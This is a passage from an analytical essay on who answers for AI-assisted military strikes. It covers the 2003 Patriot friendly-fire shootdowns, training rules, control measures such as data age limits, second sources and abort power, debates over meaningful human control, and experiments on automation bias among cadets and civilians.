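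The commander may not have this information to pass on. If a contractor keeps the error rates confidential, the commander has to ask for them or use the system only where mistakes can't hurt civilians. West goes further and argues that the law prohibits commanders from relying on a decision-support system unless they are confident their personnel will use it with appropriate care.

### The Patriot shootdowns

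During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, shot down two allied aircraft. They had learned how to operate the system but not when to distrust it. Patriot classifies objects on its radar and can fire missiles at them. A person must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. Patriot follows fixed rules and doesn't learn as newer AI does, but its crews also had to decide when to believe a machine's classification.

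*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the Patriot system by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of it. The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it came to rely on this mode, while cutting training and using less experienced crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, and operational tests before 2003 produced some of the same errors. The Army had this information, but its crews still learned to trust the system without question.

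The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed, probably because of a power fault, though it seemed to the Tornado crew to be working. A British board of inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to findings reproduced on a pilots' forum in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The board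 also criticised the criteria for classifying missiles as too loose, given what Iraq was known to have.

After the first shootdown, commanders tried to prevent another by putting the launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without a second look, but they left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once. The missile homed in on a US Navy F-18, destroying the aircraft and killing the pilot.

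The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted Patriot's defence against missiles as a substantial success. It identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
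- Patriot's largely automatic protocol, and the training to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack rather than this war.

Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny misclassification rate could be deadly. This is the same problem as the trucks in the town. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

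Very little of the blame reached the people who had decided what to teach. US Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That finding clears the crew but raises questions about whoever wrote the procedures. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general, because the director could have stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this reasoning hindsight bias and leaves open whether the Army issued the reprimand. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he describes an Army Research Laboratory assessment that traced the crews' failings to earlier decisions by developers, testers, trainers and unit commanders.

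### When training was missing

If the tactical director didn't know that a ready launcher would fire, he has a good excuse, and his ignorance counts against whoever was responsible for his training. If he knew and forgot, he is more at fault, although a design in which "ready" can mean "fire" makes the mistake easy. Both cases fit Devitt's principle that ignorance excuses people unless they kept themselves uninformed. Sometimes people above the immediate commander are more to blame, as when a battery commander can't teach test results because headquarters never released them.

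A commander also can't shift the blame back to subordinates with a general warning. Suppose the analysts learn from a slide that AI makes mistakes and that they must verify everything. They still don't know which outputs to doubt, and three minutes is too short to check them all. The warning therefore does almost nothing to protect the people at the community centre, though it protects the commander on paper.

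Even good training can't stop attention from lapsing, as it did in the Uber case. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system.

A lack of training doesn't excuse every operator. For example, an analyst may never have been taught to check the age of the data. The file calls a community centre disused, but live video shows parents dropping off children there. The analyst has a telephone and 15 minutes, but confirms the target without asking anyone. The analyst didn't need training to see that the file and the video disagree, so the lack of training did not cause this mistake. The commander is still at fault for not training the analyst, but that doesn't reduce the analyst's blame.

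Under ICRC guidance on superior orders, soldiers who carry out an illegal order are guilty if they knew, or "could reasonably have been expected" to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. Even so, the ICC probably would not convict an analyst who was merely inattentive, though the analyst might still be disciplined. If a commander mocked or punished an analyst for holding up a strike by asking questions, the commander is partly to blame when other analysts stay silent.

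### Training rules and how well armies meet them

The most direct international statement on this subject is in the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the United States drafted and 54 states had endorsed by the time West wrote. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and resist automation bias.

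American policy is firmer but narrower. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the services to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have been trained to use judgement and appropriate care. The services must also review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. But the directive applies only to weapons, so software that only proposes targets seems to fall outside it, even though its users need the same knowledge. The Pentagon's broader AI principles cover such software, but under them, relevant personnel need only have an "appropriate understanding" of it.

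Certification is also a weak test of what people know. According to Hawley, Patriot training before 2003 focused on certifying crews for duty and drilling them in set procedures, at the expense of judgement. The Army has since added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to the training, taught crews to question the system's labels, and added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the crew to consent to each engagement. Yet the Pentagon's chief of operational testing later found that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer, that crews changed jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and finds that organisations can use the same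 technology in very different ways. The technology therefore did not force the Army's habits on it.

There is much less public evidence for newer targeting software. The number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, during a war, which implies that about half of them or more had less than a year's experience with it. The figures don't show how many of those users had learned its error rates, or whether their commanders knew those rates.

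## Which control measures keep a strike under human command?

Well-trained people still make mistakes, especially when they are tired or in a hurry, so armies also restrict what one person or one weapon can do. For example, if a strike needs two signatures, a careless analyst can't cause it alone.

### Positive and procedural control

The term "positive control" comes from military airspace, where jets, drones, artillery shells and airliners share the sky. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52, Airspace Control* (2021) distinguishes it from procedural control. Under positive control, a controller identifies each aircraft, tracks it and directs it by radio in real time. Under procedural control, pilots follow rules commanders published beforehand. For example, small drones may have a block of airspace to themselves from noon until two. The radar centre that directs aircraft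 may also run air defence, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control System* (2019), so a wrong identification can end in a shootdown.

Positive control carries the least risk but needs the most radar, radio and staff. Planners should therefore use it where the commander can tolerate the least risk, and keep procedures ready in case the radar or radio fails.

Both methods apply to AI targeting. An officer exercises something like positive control by examining and approving each target, and exercises procedural control by restricting a weapon to attacking tanks in a particular valley until midnight. The phrase "positive control measures" is broader than the airspace term because it covers both the approval and the limits.

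The comparison also shows how weak human approval can be as a control. An air controller has to know what an aircraft is and where it is now. An officer who approves a strike on a building from a database entry that nobody has checked for three years does not know what the building is now or who is in it. In effect, that officer is relying on whatever procedure the intelligence agency follows for updating its records.

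### The measures, from planning to review

The table lists the main measures in the order in which an army would use them. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Failure it prevents | Cost in time | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Attacks on things the system can't tell apart, or in places nobody assessed | Hours of planning, none during the attack | The commander who set the limits |
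| Rules of engagement | Junior staff accepting risks that a senior officer would refuse | Minutes to hours if a case goes up the chain | The commander who issued the rules, and anyone who broke them |
| Maximum age for data | A strike on a building whose use has changed | Minutes with a drone overhead, perhaps a day without one | Whoever certified the date or waived the rule |
| Second source | A strike based on one faulty sensor or report | Minutes to hours | The intelligence officer who vouched for both sources |
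| Different people to find and approve the target | One person's mistake or eagerness deciding the strike | Minutes | Each person, for their own check |
| Hiding the machine's confidence at first | A reviewer copying the machine | Seconds to minutes | The reviewer |
| Recorded reasons | Approval without judgement | About a minute | The approving commander |
| Power to abort | A strike going ahead after the scene has changed | Little delay, but someone has to watch | The person assigned to watch |
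| Logs and review | The same fault recurring | None before the strike, days afterwards | The senior officer who receives the findings |

Limits on how a system is used can make up for its known weaknesses. Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its commander can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are asleep but tanks may still be moving. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, imagines a similar weapon searching for targets on stretches of road far from towns, with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander could also mark hospitals and crowded districts as no-fire areas. If that still left too much risk, a person would have to supervise the weapon or approve its targets. Decision-support software can have limits too, such as a rule that it may propose vehicles but not people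 as targets.

Rules of engagement often send a decision to a more senior officer if the strike is expected to harm many civilians. This works only if the estimate of harm is right. If the target file leaves out the family next door, the estimate can be too low for the case to reach the senior officer.

A maximum age for targeting data addresses errors like the one that appears to have led to the Minab strike. For example, a rule might forbid approving a building as a target unless someone has observed it in the past 30 days. Planners can follow this rule for many fixed targets even in a fast campaign, because they choose those targets before the war starts and can check them then.

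A second source helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. In the earlier example of a town where 50 of 1,000 trucks were military, about two thirds of the software's flags were wrong. If a second sensor with the same error rates but independent errors must agree, the two together flag about 40 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so only a fifth of the flags are wrong. However, they miss about ten military trucks instead of five. If the second source is really a copy of the first, nothing improves. Wood adds that requiring every sensor to agree can be too strict. For example, tanks on soft ground may barely shake it, so a seismic sensor would never confirm them.

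Having one person find a target and another approve it can fail for a similar reason. In the Kunduz strike, the headquarters was also a second check, but it missed that the hospital was on its own no-strike list. The second person needs their own evidence and a specific question to answer, such as whether the coordinates are on the no-strike list. Otherwise, each person may assume that the other has checked.

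Hiding the machine's confidence score is meant to make the reviewer form an opinion first. Wood argues that when a machine gives its recommendation first, it frames everything the person thinks afterwards. But armies use scores to decide which targets people look at, so a reviewer who can't see the score may still guess that anything on the screen scored highly. Mixing in some low-scoring cases would make that guess less reliable, but would take up more of the reviewer's time.

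Recording reasons can also take a lot of time. At roughly 340 targets a day, one minute per target adds up to nearly six hours. But the record lets an investigator see whether the officer ever weighed the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. It is much less useful if the officer only ticks a box or signs reasons drafted by a language model.

Aborting a strike requires a working link to the weapon, and an enemy may jam that link. Miller would have commanders decide beforehand what a supervised weapon does if it loses contact. If the mission is lawful only with supervision, the weapon must stop attacking when it loses contact. If the weapon can't follow such an instruction, the commander should plan as though nobody will be supervising it.

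Logs help only if investigators can use them to work out why a system failed. If they can't, Miller thinks the commander will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. This gives armies a reason to buy systems whose outputs people can explain, even if a more opaque system does slightly better in tests.

### Does control require judgement at the moment of attack?

Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when he called for such control over "individual attacks". Human Rights Watch has also argued that controlling an overall operation is not enough. If they are right, limits set in advance cannot replace a person's judgement about each attack.

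Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own experience to defend human judgement. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all placed the enemy in one location, so he authorised his men to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence, but he also thinks it can't infer people's intentions on a chaotic street, where a crouching child may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

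His story supports his case best on accountability. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and nobody had to reconstruct who had set which threshold months earlier. The story doesn't show that human judgement at the moment of attack prevents mistakes, since he was there, had several sources and was still wrong.

Wood argues that a person can have meaningful control without supervising the attack. Soldiers already use anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves after launch. Strictly requiring human supervision of each attack would also forbid defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control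 depends on having competent people in the policy loop. This excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because people no longer set their rules.

On Wood's account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it but is grossly negligent. Showing that a commander had control therefore helps establish who should answer for a strike, but it doesn't show that the strike was acceptable.

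Wood also thinks that decision-support systems can threaten control more than autonomous weapons do, even though a person approves every strike. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon must think beforehand about the targets, the bystanders and what could go wrong, whereas an analyst who receives a recommendation can defer to it. Wood calls this "will-offloading" and contrasts it with using a machine to extend one's will. The danger is real, but it depends on how people work as well as on the type of system. A commander launching an autonomous weapon could carelessly accept a search area that software suggested, and an analyst could study the evidence before seeing the system's recommendation. Wood accepts that design and training make a difference.

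*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who decide before an attack have time to think but know less about the situation, while people who decide during it may know more but have little time. It recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust at the last minute. Van Diggelen and colleagues also find it hard to say when a machine has stopped carrying out a human decision and started making its own. A guided torpedo fired at a chosen ship is clearly carrying out a human decision, but a vessel with orders to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat has much more to interpret.

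### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write down their decisions in an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous system that they won't be able to supervise. The directive would describe the system, the conditions and missions it is authorised for, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and specify what the system must record.

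To prepare a directive, the commander would rehearse with lawyers and technical experts in simulations. The simulations would slow down fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea drones, so that people could judge each step at a human pace. Senior officers would have to understand the directives for the systems under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for their use. Devitt argues that a justified weapon should have a directive, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

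The model is the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Devitt cites extensive evidence that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of what might happen. Devitt answers that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions and can't change their minds about the agreement.

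There are other reasons to doubt the analogy. Patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas commanders impose risks on strangers. An enemy, unlike an illness, would also look for loopholes in the directive. The proposal is more convincing as a way to establish who is accountable. A signed directive shows what the commander knew and accepted. If someone gave the commander only partial information to suit an agenda, investigators could ask who withheld the rest.

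### The American objection and the command model

At the UN talks in 2019, the American delegation said that "meaningful human control" was an ambiguous term that "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". Its priority was that machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that reliably hits what its commander wants would meet this standard even if nobody were watching it, while a weapon operated by remote control might not, for instance if the video was too blurred to show the target.

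The objection has some force, because people who agree on the phrase can mean incompatible things by it. But "intention" has gaps too, since a commander may intend to destroy every armoured vehicle in an area without having thought about who lives there.

Miller, an army lawyer, proposes to define meaningful human control as the control that a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger, he points out, but the law still expects them to control the operation. A weapon would have to let its commander do three things:

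- understand what it can and can't do, and explain this to subordinates;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
- investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

This is clearer than the original phrase and uses duties that officers already know. It also ties control to what subordinates understand, which a rule about supervision alone would not do. Its weakness is that it leaves the hardest question to the commander, who must decide when limits on time and place are enough and when a person has to watch, and two reasonable commanders could decide differently about the same road.

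The positions have moved closer together. Article 36 (2025) now counts limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the core elements of meaningful control. The UN expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), lists similar limits under the newer phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair has asked governments whether people can exercise such control before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The ICRC (2026) wants both advance limits and human supervisors who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off. The main disagreement is therefore over whether limits alone can ever be enough.

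Tight limits also make autonomous systems less useful militarily. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a separate work with the same main title as Devitt's, describes the apparent paradox of buying such systems and then restricting them so much that they lose their advantages.

### A box on the map and two hours

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. The commander gives it a box on the map, four kilometres by five, and two hours starting at noon. It may attack any tank in the box, and it has one warhead. A drone has just counted six tanks there, along with two bulldozers repairing a road. In tests, the munition identified a tank as a tank on 90 percent of passes, and wrongly identified a bulldozer as a tank on 30 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

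The commander can foresee that, unless the munition malfunctions, there will be at most one explosion, inside the box and before two o'clock. The commander can also foresee a 10 percent chance that the munition attacks a bulldozer, if it is equally likely to pass over any of the eight vehicles. Each pass over all eight would produce on average 5.4 correct identifications and 0.6 wrong ones, so 10 percent of identifications would be wrong (0.6 ÷ 6.0).

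But that figure holds only while the tanks stay. If they drive away at quarter past twelve, before the munition has attacked, any attack it makes on the remaining vehicles will be a mistake. If its errors are independent from pass to pass, the chance that it has attacked a bulldozer after five passes over each is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If it instead classifies each bulldozer the same way every time, the chance stays at 51 percent however long it circles. The commander knew the error rate at launch but had no way of knowing that the tanks would leave.

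The munition can also identify a tank correctly and still kill civilians. At one o'clock a tank might park beside a house where a family is eating lunch. The commander can't weigh those deaths then, so he or she must judge at noon whether destroying one tank would justify the harm in the worst place where it might plausibly stop. If not, the commander should mark the houses as no-fire areas and leave enough distance for the blast. The order itself is also legally disputed. SIPRI (2023) reports that some argue a class of targets, such as tanks, can count as the "specific military objective" that the law requires, while others disagree.

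The commander could wait until night, when the road crew has probably gone home, or give the munition 20 minutes instead of two hours. The commander could also keep the drone overhead and require its crew to renew the munition's permission to attack every ten minutes. If the crew saw the tanks leave, or lost contact, the permission would lapse and the munition would end its mission without attacking. The commander would lose some chances to hit a tank this way, and the drone crew would be occupied for two hours.

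If the commander makes none of these changes and a bulldozer driver dies, the testers answer for the 30 percent figure and the drone crew answers for the noon count. The commander answers for choosing two hours, knowing that tanks move. The crew shares the blame if it watched the tanks leave and could have aborted the strike but didn't. If nobody was watching, the commander must also explain why.

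## How well do people check the targets that AI proposes?

A drone crew can stop a munition after the tanks have left only if someone notices they are gone. Most other safeguards also depend on a person noticing a mistake, and researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's wrong advice. Very few of these tests involved working analysts. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a pilot study with four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force, and notes that hardly anyone has the training and experience to take part. The larger experiments use cadets, students or members of the public.

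### Advice that people can check

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. An adviser, described to the cadets as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

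In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in practice rounds. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are lower because they include rounds where the AI was right.) The cadets switched almost twice as often when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they had read that it was still being tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it gives whoever writes the description a lot of influence.

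Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career, knew more about AI, and did the task three years later. They were students rather than tired officers on a night shift, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice what the software has missed.

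The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure probably includes many rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so the figure would otherwise mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct suggestions.

The civilians came from an earlier and larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about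 a subject overestimate how much they know.

This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make new users trust it more than they should. But the study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, and it didn't train anyone. Only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the best-informed people is uncertain.

### Advice that people can't check

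In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried, without seeing the marked images again. A robot gave its opinion, the participants could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot warned that it could be wrong, but its opinions were in fact random.

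When a robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online experiment with 423. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. A machine that gave its opinion in a plain text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid robot (65 percent compared with 68), so a label on a map could probably have a similar effect.

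These numbers are alarming, but the participants weren't necessarily careless. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a more capable partner is reasonable, but they were wrong to believe without evidence that the robot was good at the task. Holbrook and colleagues also say that they did not intend the task to model how armies identify targets.

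The cadets could look at the aircraft again, whereas Holbrook's participants had nothing left to check. This probably explains much of why the cadets resisted wrong advice much better, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Real analysts face both situations. An analyst watching children on live video is more like the cadets, while one who relies on a machine translation from a language they can't read is more like Holbrook's participants.

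Expertise seems to help as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had specialists doing tasks that fitted their own work. Three of the nine that found bias also had specialists doing realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the rest paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Holbrook's figures therefore probably overstate how often a trained analyst would defer to a machine whose advice was random.

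Approving a strike also means judging whether the expected harm is excessive, which people cannot check against an image. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 moved towards that option. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended sparing civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their choice again.

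Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Still, the result suggests that a commander's view of what is proportionate could depend partly on which recommendation came last.

### Whose decision does it feel like?

People may check less carefully if a decision doesn't feel like their own. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused something the sense of agency. They sometimes measure it by asking people how much time passed between an action and its result, because people tend to judge the gap as shorter when they feel they caused the result.

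Soldiers have a duty to obey orders but also to disobey illegal ones, as *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) points out. In its experiments, participants could give another person a painful electric shock for money, either by choice or on orders. People who worked in a strict hierarchy had a weaker sense of agency, even when they chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger one.

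*Only giving orders?* (2018) considers how an order might affect whether the commander and the subordinate feel responsible. On an optimistic view, the commander feels responsible even if the subordinate does not. On a pessimistic view, neither does, because the commander didn't carry out the act and the subordinate didn't choose it. An earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues fits the pessimistic view, since neither leaders nor followers showed signs of feeling that they had caused the final outcome.

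*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) compared people who gave orders with people who only passed them on. The two groups differed in their sense of responsibility but not in their sense of agency. The comparison did not include people who carried out the act themselves, so it can't show whether the sense of agency was high or low in both groups.

Although none of these experiments asked people to approve targets, they make it plausible that an analyst who recommends a strike and a commander who approves it could each feel that the other made the decision. If so, each may check the target less carefully than they would alone.

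### How many mistakes get through?

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, about the time given in disputed reports from Gaza. The review takes about 5.6 hours. If 100 of the proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 30 percent of those, 70 wrong targets remain. The number of wrong targets remaining is the number of proposals times the share that are wrong times the share of errors the reviewer misses (here, 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.70).

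The table changes the time, the error rate and the share of errors caught. All the rates are invented.

| Case | Time per target | Total time | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Slower review | 3 minutes | 50 hours | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Much slower review | 15 minutes | 250 hours | 100 | 90% | 10 |
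| Better software | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Better software, but the reviewer stops checking | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Unfamiliar terrain | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 300 | 30% | 210 |

Better software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. But in the table, good software leaves fewer wrong targets than the starting case even when the reviewer catches nothing, so complacency is a good reason to test reviewers but not to prefer worse software.

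The experiments leave a wide range for the share of wrong targets that reviewers would catch. About 8 of every 100 wrong targets would get through if reviewers did as well as the West Point cadets, but about two thirds would if they deferred as often as Holbrook's online participants.

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured the effect of time pressure. Volunteers used a set of rules to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or harmless, taking 9 to 15 seconds per object. Someone who followed the rules perfectly would label 4.6 percent of harmless objects as hostile. Each two-minute round had 6 to 15 objects, and the researchers analysed results from 18 participants. The results roughly fitted a simple model in which a person finishes up to ten objects and each remaining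 object has an even chance of being labelled hostile or harmless.

Under this model, a reviewer with enough time would approve about 5 of the 100 wrong proposals. A reviewer with time to review only two thirds of them would approve about 20, if coin tosses decided the rest (67 × 0.046 + 33 × 0.5). If the unit instead approved every unfinished case by default, about 36 would get through. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they rarely have such clear rules.

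Kaza and colleagues also found that people and software did better together when the software used its data on each object to pick the cases where human review would help most. This makes good use of limited time, but it depends on the software identifying the cases it might have wrong. If it relies on an old database entry and rates a wrong answer with high confidence, a person might never review that case.

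A large army can often spend more time checking each target. At the American pace of roughly 340 targets a day in Iran, spending 15 minutes on each would take 85 hours of work a day, or 11 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The work would take more analysts if the software also proposed many targets that nobody struck, and trained analysts may be hard to find. Even so, a headquarters that allows only 20 seconds per target has usually chosen to do so, through its decisions about how many analysts to assign and how fast to work.

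### Somalia after Maven, and the case for AI

Experiments can't show whether AI makes real strikes more or less dangerous for civilians. Airwars and The Intercept examined this question in an analysis of American strikes in Somalia, published in November 2026. Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

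The timing doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The number of American strikes then grew from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians even without AI. Somalia was also an unusual place to test Maven. In an interview that Shabibi quotes, Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called it "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

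A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, but the number that used it is still classified. The Somalia analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven harmed civilians. It is a stronger challenge to officials' claim that AI makes strikes safer, because the Pentagon has the data to test that claim and hasn't released it.

There is still a reasonable case that AI can reduce harm. Dorsey, who mostly warns about its risks, accepts that decision-support systems can sometimes help protect civilians, citing a 2022 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. Software could catch some human mistakes. At Kunduz, a program that compared the crew's coordinates with the no-strike list would have flagged the hospital. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According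 to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) asked people to check whether software had aligned medical images correctly. After weighting the cases by how often each kind of error really happens, it found that people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 68 percent of the time with an AI that explained its answers, even though they often missed the AI's mistakes. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes a similar pattern in older research related to aviation. People with a machine's help did better than people without it when the machine worked, and worse when it made an error.

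Whether AI helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose analysts judge 80 percent of cases correctly on their own, 95 percent when the AI's advice is correct and 50 percent when it is wrong. Correct advice then adds 15 points and wrong advice subtracts 30, so the AI helps overall if it is wrong less than a third of the time. The same system could easily be below that error rate at a desert depot and above it in a town.

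### Is automation bias an excuse?

Coco imagines a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and requests its operator's permission to fire. The operator trusts the drone and agrees. Like anyone who makes an honest mistake about a target, the operator probably lacks the intent the ICC requires. Automation bias helps explain the mistake, but it isn't a special defence here.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that courts treat "wilful blindness" (deliberately avoiding the truth) as a form of knowledge. Coco answers that even a wilfully blind operator may not have intended to attack civilians, and notes that no ICC ruling has endorsed the proposal. The ICTY's recklessness standard could cover operators who foresaw that the machine might be wrong, but not those who had no reason to doubt it.

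Moral blame depends more on what the operator could have checked. If the video showed a family getting into the car, the operator ignored visible evidence, and the West Point results suggest that most people can resist wrong advice in that position. An operator with 20 seconds and no way to check is more like one of Devitt's "cooked apples". Most people would probably make the same mistake under those conditions, so more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the review. Automation bias is now so well known that a commander who relies on hurried approvals can't plausibly call the resulting mistakes unforeseeable.

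The operator may get the blame anyway, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone", an idea she developed from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish argues that a moral one protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who often had little control over it. A reviewer who catches 30 of 100 errors could be blamed in this way for approving the other 70.

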